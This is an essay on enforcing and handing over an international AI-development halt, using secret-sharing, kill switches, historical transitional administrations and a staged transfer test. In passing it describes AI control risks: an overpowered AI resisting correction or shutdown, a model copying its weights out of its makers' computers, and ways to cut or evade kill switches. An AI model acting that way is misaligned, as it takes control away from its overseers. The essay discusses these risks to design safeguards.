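Cryptographers can divide a secret so that several people must cooperate to recover it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. A small 2-of-3 example shows how it works:

1. The secret is 7. Choose another number at random, here 3, and draw the line 7 + 3*x*. Do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.
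2. Work out the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The results are 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5 modulo 11. Give one of these shares to each of three parties, A, B and C.
3. Suppose A and B cooperate. The line moves from 10 to 2 between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. That is a change of −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from A's share gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret.
4. A and C can do the same. Their shares differ by −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, which is again 3 a step. B and C have shares that differ by 3, and going back two steps from B's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, or 7.
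5. A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line does so. A's share therefore reveals nothing about the secret.

In practice, the parties would encrypt the AI's weights and use this method on the decryption key, which is a far larger number. They could require three or more shares by using a curve instead of a straight line.

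Secret-sharing the decryption key protects a stored copy of the AI's weights. To run the AI, someone has to reassemble the key, decrypt the weights and load them into a computer. Whoever runs that computer then controls the model, and can give it instructions and may be able to copy it. An enforcement system has to run day and night, so secret-sharing would mainly protect its backups. It also does nothing about copies the holder made before encrypting the weights.

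MacAskill's plan combines split storage of the weights with control over the running system. If the technology allows, his project would encrypt the weights and give a part to each of its nine founding countries. Six of the nine, or two-thirds, would have to agree to decrypt the weights. Half of the computers would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought says both safeguards are meant to stop the United States from breaking the agreement and taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

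The shutdown switches work while the weights are in use, when the divided key can't protect them. But a host country could copy a running model or disable a switch by cutting its cable. It would be safer if the computers stopped unless they received a fresh code from the founders every few days, because cutting the cable would then shut them down.

A kill switch is also riskier in a halt than in MacAskill's project. If a founder wrongly stops a project that is building AI, the world loses some time, but wrongly stopping an enforcement system gives secret projects an opening. If each of nine founders independently had a 2% chance a year of wrongly stopping the system, it would happen about once every six years. This is another reason for such switches to leave the system's monitoring on.

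### Reducing the system to monitoring

The recipient could keep the system as a detector and take away its means of acting. An AI that is good at finding hidden data centres is probably also good at breaking into them, so in practice the recipient would do this by restricting the system's connections. It could receive satellite images, chip records and electricity data through one-way links, and send reports only to inspectors.

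Governments would then have to stop the violators themselves. Under the illustrative figures used earlier, a government with 10,000 H100 chips could train a dangerous model in about twelve days, so other states would need to have remote off switches or an agreed response ready before any alarm. The halt would work well against small countries and secret company projects, but much less well against a great power that nobody wanted to confront.

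Rival states would fear a system that only detected violations less than one that could also shut down their computers. It would still be a powerful intelligence tool, since it would reveal where each country kept its chips, including military ones. Its reports would have to go to several states at once, because a state that received them first could use them for spying. A former holder that kept a copy of the original system could reconnect it and regain the power it had given up.

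### Leaving the system running as a limited guardian

The parties could instead give the AI fixed instructions to stop dangerous AI development and do nothing else, and let it decide individual cases. This would make it hard for any government to use the system against a rival, and enforcement wouldn't stall when key-holders disagreed. The recipient's job would be to review these instructions and replace the AI if necessary.

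Rost's April 2026 paper tests an arrangement of this kind. He imagines an AI far more capable than any human institution, with authority over one task, such as checking compliance with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and have to reauthorise it periodically. He also assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. Even so, he finds at least four failures that come from the structure of the arrangement:

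- Citizens can't judge whether the AI's reasons are acceptable if they can't follow them. Better tools might reveal hidden reasoning, but they wouldn't help if the reasoning were beyond human understanding.
- The AI could interfere with people arbitrarily and nobody could effectively contest it. Philosophers in the republican tradition call this domination, even if the AI never misuses its power.
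- The AI's job would tend to grow. Legislatures would give it more tasks because it did them well, emergencies would push it past its limits, and the limits themselves would be unclear.
- Everything would depend on one AI, so a single fault could bring down the whole arrangement.

Rost thinks better institutions might fix the last two, for example by having independent reviewers check that the AI stays within its mandate and several AIs check one another. He thinks the first two need political theory that doesn't exist yet. Correcting or shutting down the AI is also an unsolved technical problem, since an AI far more capable than its overseers could presumably resist both. He contrasts the AI with the dictators of the Roman Republic, who received emergency powers for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC, but he lived among people who could have punished him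 for staying in power.

One objection is that an AI was bound to fail Rost's tests, because he takes them from democratic theory. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, and that central banks do fairly well on accountability. This answers the charge of bias, but much of his verdict still follows from his assumption that the AI is vastly more capable than everyone else. An AI guarding a halt might not need to be that capable. People can also check its results when it looks for chips, because inspectors can go and see whether a data centre is there. Rost suggests restricting an AI to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

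His objection about understanding is therefore fairly weak against a guardian that finds chips, but stronger against one that decides which research is dangerous, since few people could tell whether a banned project would have led to superintelligence. The domination objection applies to both kinds of guardian if they can shut down any country's computers. It also applies to a human council with the same system, an option Rost's paper doesn't compare with the AI, though people can vote a council out or wait for its members to retire. A guardian would be easier to accept if it could only order short shutdowns that lapsed unless humans confirmed them.

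### Why a limited AI might buy little time

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that the people in charge might rush even if a guardian works perfectly and nobody outside can build a rival. He considers a "limited AI" that removes outside competition so that its makers can take their time designing a "Sovereign AI", a much more powerful system that would pursue goals of its own.

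In his main scenario, a group of people repeatedly enhance their intelligence, then a limited AI turns them into software and gives them unlimited time to think. The most recently enhanced members realise that the latest enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they can vote to take away these members' influence. The changed members therefore have a reason to persuade everyone to launch the Sovereign AI soon, using a popular proposal that nobody has examined properly. They may well succeed, because they are the most capable minds in the group.

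The danger is that the proposal has a hidden flaw. Cederborg's example is a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In this version, an imaginary parliament represents everyone's wishes. It gave extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed for years. Cederborg adds that being able to build an AI that pursues a chosen goal is different from being able to notice that the goal is bad.

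His other scenario involves only ordinary politics. Suppose that a limited AI will permit a Sovereign AI if two-thirds of voters agree, and that 72% now favour a particular design but that share is falling by one point a year. In six years it will be 66%, just below the threshold, so supporters have a strong reason to hold the vote before then, even if another thirty years of study would be wiser.

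These scenarios show that a halt could end early in this way, but not how likely that is. Cederborg thinks this is enough, because he is answering people who assume there will be plenty of time to study which goals to give an AI. The scenario with enhanced minds is very different from any halt now under discussion, but a shrinking majority could arise in any council or assembly that can end a halt. Requiring two votes ten years apart would remove much of that majority's temptation to end the halt early. The majority in the example would have shrunk to 62% by the second vote, so it would gain nothing by rushing the first. The requirement would also have to apply to changes in the voting rules, and it would delay a justified end to the halt by ten years.

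### Destroying the system and proving it

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had part of a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them, explains that the bombs lost their purpose when the military threat to the country eased in the late 1980s. Many outside observers suspect that the white minority government also didn't want to leave them to a successor led by the African National Congress. If so, the holder of an enforcement system may likewise prefer to destroy it rather than give it to a recipient it distrusts.

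F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and gave the written order to dismantle its nuclear bombs on 26 February 1990. Workers melted down the uranium and cut up, melted or blew up the sensitive parts, while a retired academic audited the process. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, and the last of the bomb uranium went back to the national atomic energy corporation that September. The government then declared its nuclear material to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. De Klerk revealed them on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying most of the secret documents.

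The inspectors therefore had to check a dismantling they hadn't seen. They went through thousands of operating records to estimate how much bomb-grade uranium South Africa could have made, and compared this with what it had declared. They matched the numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each bomb, and watched workers fill two test shafts with sand and concrete. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that the amounts were consistent and that no sensitive parts seemed to remain. But the evidence had gaps, such as missing records for the dismantling of the first bomb.

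Doubts about South Africa's disarmament lasted for years. South African History Online's *A book claims that SA's Nuclear weapons programme has continued since 1993* describes a 1995 book alleging that the country had 24 bombs instead of six, a claim President Nelson Mandela rejected. The IAEA did not list South Africa among the countries where it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The country also kept some of its highly enriched uranium, and NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, put the amount at about 84 kilograms as of 2015.

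Proving that an AI is gone would be much harder. The inspectors in South Africa could add up the uranium because any used in a hidden bomb would be missing from somewhere else, but copying an AI's weights leaves the original complete. A terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. South Africa's testing equipment had also depended on special software, and the inspectors' report cites only the government's word that this software was destroyed.

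The inspectors counted a part as destroyed if, for example, restoring it would take at least as much time and money as building a new one. An AI fails that test if a single copy survives, because copying takes hours and training takes months. The holder might not know the copy exists. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) warns that spies could steal a model's weights and that a powerful model might copy itself out of its makers' computers.

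Destruction is easier to verify if the holder plans for it before training begins. If the holder trains and runs the system in one guarded building, and the only link to the outside carries one megabit per second, sending out a terabyte would take about 93 days. Observers from rival states could watch that link and search everyone who leaves. These measures would be far better than a promise made afterwards that no copies remain, though they wouldn't prove it, since a compressed version would get out sooner.

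Destroying the system could also restart the race. When South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, its neighbours had none and weren't building any, so nobody rushed to take its place. After a halt, several countries would have the chips and scientists to build a replacement, and each would suspect the others, or the old holder, of having kept a copy. The first to rebuild would gain the power that the holder gave up. Better algorithms would make rebuilding easier every year, unless the ban on research held.

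Destroying the system makes sense if it is the greater danger, for instance because inspectors have caught it lying. Otherwise, the recipient should first show that human inspectors and simpler software can find hidden clusters without it, because the recipient can destroy the system later but can't rebuild it without breaking the halt.

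## Testing a recipient and transferring the powers in stages

Before a holder gives up its ability to step back in, it needs to know whether the recipient can do the work. No institution has ever run a halt, so the holder has to test candidates instead of relying on their records. The closest historical evidence comes from transitional administrations, in which outsiders govern a territory until a local government can take over. These cases may make handing over a halt look safer than it is, because foreign troops can return if a new government fails, but nobody could reverse the creation of a misaligned superintelligence.

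### Four transitional administrations

| Territory | Outside ruler | What set the timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Timor | United Nations, 1999–2002 | A vote for independence, then an agreed date | Transfer on 20 May 2002, but foreign troops returned in 2006 |
| Iraq | Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003–04 | A date chosen seven months ahead | Transfer on 28 June 2004, without control of security |
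| Kosovo | United Nations, since 1999 | Standards that Kosovo had to meet | Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but the UN mission remains |
| Bosnia | High Representative, since 1995 | Five objectives and two conditions | No transfer yet |

In August 1999, 78.5% of voters in East Timor chose independence from Indonesia, and militias backed by the Indonesian army then destroyed much of the territory. That October, the Security Council gave a UN administration full power to govern. From July 2000 its cabinet had four Timorese and four foreign members, and an all-Timorese cabinet replaced it in September 2001. East Timor became independent in May 2002, but the UN remained responsible for security for another two years.

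The last peacekeepers left in 2005. A year later the new army and police fought each other, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. Foreign troops returned, and UN police took over again. This time they gave policing back one district at a time, between May 2009 and March 2011. A district qualified only if, among other things, at least 80% of its eligible officers had passed vetting.

Paul Bremer, the American who led the Coalition Provisional Authority in Iraq, at first wanted Iraqis to write a constitution and hold elections before they took power. As resistance to the occupation grew, he agreed in November 2003 to hand over to an unelected interim government by 30 June 2004. In April 2004 heavy fighting tested the new Iraqi security forces. One American general estimated that 40% of them left their posts and another 10% worked against the Americans. Bremer still transferred power, two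 days early for fear of attacks, while American-led troops kept control of security. A delay would also have done harm, because the occupation itself was adding to the resistance.

The UN took over the administration of Kosovo in June 1999, after NATO's war with Serbia. From 2002 it followed a policy called "standards before status", under which Kosovo had to make progress in areas such as the rule of law and minority rights before talks could begin on whether it would become independent. After riots killed 19 people in March 2004, the Secretary-General asked Kai Eide, a Norwegian ambassador, to review the policy (United Nations, *Letter dated 17 November 2004 from the Secretary-General*, 2004).

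In his second review, in 2005, Eide called the situation "grim" for a multi-ethnic society but recommended starting talks anyway. According to UN News' *Kosovo* (2005), he thought there would never be a good moment. He told RFE/RL that waiting a few more months would achieve little on the standards. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008. The UN mission continues because its mandate has no end date and Russia can veto its closure. The United States has repeatedly called for it to close, most recently in a Security Council debate that the mission summarised (UNMIK, 2025).

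The 1995 Dayton Agreement ended the war in Bosnia and created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. In 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organisations, let the High Representative make binding decisions and remove elected officials. The council began preparing to close the office in 2006, but its steering board postponed the closure in *Maintaining Progress* (2007), aiming for 30 June 2008 instead.

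That date passed too. In February 2008 the Peace Implementation Council (2008) had listed five objectives and two conditions that Bosnia must meet first. One objective is to divide public property between the national government and the regions. One condition was an agreement with the European Union, which Bosnia signed that June. The other condition is a "positive assessment" of the country by the board itself.

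*Agenda 5+2*, from the Office of the High Representative (OHR), acknowledges that political gridlock has blocked the list. The *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) found no progress on public property and called a solution highly unlikely in the short to medium term. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced in May 2026 that he would step down, and BSS's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026) reported an acting replacement at the end of June. By late October the United States and the EU had not agreed on a permanent successor, according to Sarajevo Times' *Bosnia and Herzegovina before the UN Security Council on October 30* (2026).

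### The cost of letting the outgoing ruler judge

In East Timor, the main parties had accepted the result before the transfer began, the UN gave up civilian government before security, and foreign forces could return. In Kosovo and Bosnia, people who disliked the likely result could block it. Leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of Bosnia, want the High Representative gone, but they also reject court rulings on public property, which prevents Bosnia from meeting an objective required for that. Iraq had a firm date, but nothing that happened before it could change the plan. Four cases are too few to tell how much of this was due to the method of transfer. East Timor was small and its voters mostly agreed, which would have helped under any method.

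The Bosnian conditions also show the problem with letting an outgoing ruler judge whether its successor is ready. A "positive assessment" has no fixed content, so no achievement guarantees one. The main evidence on whether the country still needs the office comes from the office's own reports. Local politicians also get little practice. Schmidt amended the election law himself in 2023 and decided how to pay for new voting technology in 2025. His warnings about secession may be accurate, but an outsider can't easily tell an honest warning from one meant to preserve the office. The holder of an enforcement system would have far more to lose than Schmidt did.

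Eide was useful in Kosovo partly because he worked for neither the UN mission nor the local government. Tests of a recipient likewise need auditors chosen by neither the current holder of the powers nor the recipient.

### Exit plans in the AI proposals

Scher and colleagues set conditions but no date, as in Bosnia. Besides progress on alignment, the conditions might include strong controls on misuse and solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. The United States and China would judge whether the conditions were met. They would invite all members to a review conference every three years but would not have to adopt members' recommendations.

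Critics who favour slowing AI development over stopping it complain that this draft treaty has no exit plan and that its ban on research would slow the alignment work on which an exit depends. Defenders reply that a governing body able to change the rules is an exit plan. The body could approve new development once researchers made a credible case that it was safe, and its members would by then know much more than anyone drafting a treaty today. One defender expects that safety researchers could ask the body for more computing power if they needed it. A critic answered that a body approving such projects would be running the controlled slowdown that the critics had wanted from the start.

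The draft does provide a way out, as its defenders say. But Bosnia's overseers could have closed their office at any meeting since 2006 and haven't. The draft's conditions also test whether AI is safe, not whether the council is still fit to run the halt or should be replaced by another body.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought sets a deadline without a test, as in Iraq. Its interim terms must give way to permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, but it doesn't say what the permanent body must be able to do before it takes over. One of his aims is to avoid locking in major decisions. An expert committee would settle any disagreement about whether AGI had arrived. Choosing that committee isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably use its majority of the votes to pick the members and influence when the five years began. For a halt, the countdown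 should start on the day the halt begins, which nobody could dispute.

A better plan would set a date, so that someone has to decide, and include a test to show whether the chosen recipient is ready.

### A test in four stages

Nobody has published a test of this kind for a halt, so these pass marks are suggestions.

| Stage | Pass mark | Sign of failure | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect alongside the holder, for one year | Finds hidden clusters about as often as the holder does | Finds far fewer, or copies the holder's reports | One more year with new staff or a partner agency |
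| Handle staged violations, for one year | Finds 45 of 46 planted clusters, reaches each within 24 hours, and wrongly accuses at most one of 20 innocent sites | Goes easier on powerful members | One retake, with new sites |
| Take over the least dangerous powers, for two years | Auditors find the chip register and licences accurate | Grants unexplained exemptions, or leaves hard cases to the holder | The holder takes back that one power for six months |
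| Receive force and custody of the enforcement system, for one year | Carries out every properly approved shutdown drill and refuses every improper order | An order takes effect without the required approvals | The system only monitors, and a caretaker named in advance takes over |

**Parallel inspections.** The holder's and recipient's teams should search separately and write their reports before comparing them. Each team's score is the share of the other's clusters that it also found. Suppose the holder finds 80 hidden clusters, the recipient finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The recipient scores 60% (48 of 80) and the holder scores 80% (48 of 60). If the searches were independent, the holder's 80 clusters are about 80% of the total, so there are about 100. The teams found 92 between them, which leaves about eight that both missed. The number missed would be higher if both teams searched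 in the same way and overlooked the same places.

The recipient in this example would fail. A recipient should have to match the holder, not score perfectly, because the holder keeps the powers if the recipient fails. A standard that the holder couldn't meet either would keep the holder in place indefinitely.

**Staged violations.** The audit with 30 planted clusters described earlier would fail too many good recipients. A recipient that finds 99% of clusters would still miss at least one of the 30, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. A test with 46 clusters and one permitted miss would fail that recipient only 8% of the time, and it is just as hard to pass for a poor recipient that misses one cluster in ten. The poor recipient has a 5% chance of passing by luck, which rises to 9% with one retake and 39% with ten attempts.

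Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year per country, so the 66 planted and innocent sites would have to be spread across at least four countries or exempted from the cap. Some should be in the United States and China. The council should vote on a penalty before the auditors reveal that the violation was staged, because finding a cluster is useless if the members won't act on it. In April 2004, many Iraqi soldiers and police left their posts because of intimidation, a problem better equipment wouldn't have solved. The auditors would have to end the exercise before anyone imposed sanctions or used force, and a few officials in rival governments should know about it in case it causes a crisis.

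The powers should be transferred in order of how much damage the recipient could do with each before someone corrected it, starting with the least. An error in the chip register is easy to fix, so the register should go first. Inspections and licences for small projects can follow, perhaps starting in countries with few chips, much as the UN handed over policing in East Timor district by district. At this stage the recipient could also be allowed to tighten the training limits, but not yet to loosen them, because a dangerous model trained under looser limits would still exist after the limits were tightened again.

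Scher and colleagues' hypothetical path to their agreement follows a similar order. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and exchange information, then test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then accept binding limits.

The holder's right to take a power back has to expire, or it would resemble the High Representative's powers in Bosnia. A power taken back should return to the recipient after six months unless the auditors agree to an extension.

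**Force and custody.** The Baruch Plan failed partly over whether the United States should give up its bombs before or after controls were working. Transferring the powers in stages would make that dispute easier to settle, because the recipient would have inspected the holder's own data centres for years before the holder gave up its power to use force. Whether the parties transfer the system whole or split control of it, the final drills should include orders that lack the required approvals, to test whether the operators refuse them. During this year the holder could suspend the system but not direct it, and afterwards it would lose the power to suspend it as well.

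Auditors should keep testing the recipient with planted violations for at least five years after the last transfer, because East Timor's army and police began fighting each other four years after independence.

### The cost of waiting

These stages take five years if everything goes well. At the illustrative rates used earlier, spending those five years under the holder instead of the recipient is as bad as a single 10% risk of collapse. Judged on persistence alone, the tests are therefore worth the wait only if they remove more risk than that from the transfer. Running the first two stages together would reduce the 10% figure to about 8%.

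The charter should also set a final deadline, for example seven years after the halt begins. If the recipient hasn't passed by then, the powers should go to a backup that has already passed the first two stages. This would remove most of the holder's reason to make the recipient fail. But the transfer would be riskier, because the backup would take over licensing and force with less preparation than the recipient was meant to have. The backup would still have passed more tests than Iraq's interim government had.
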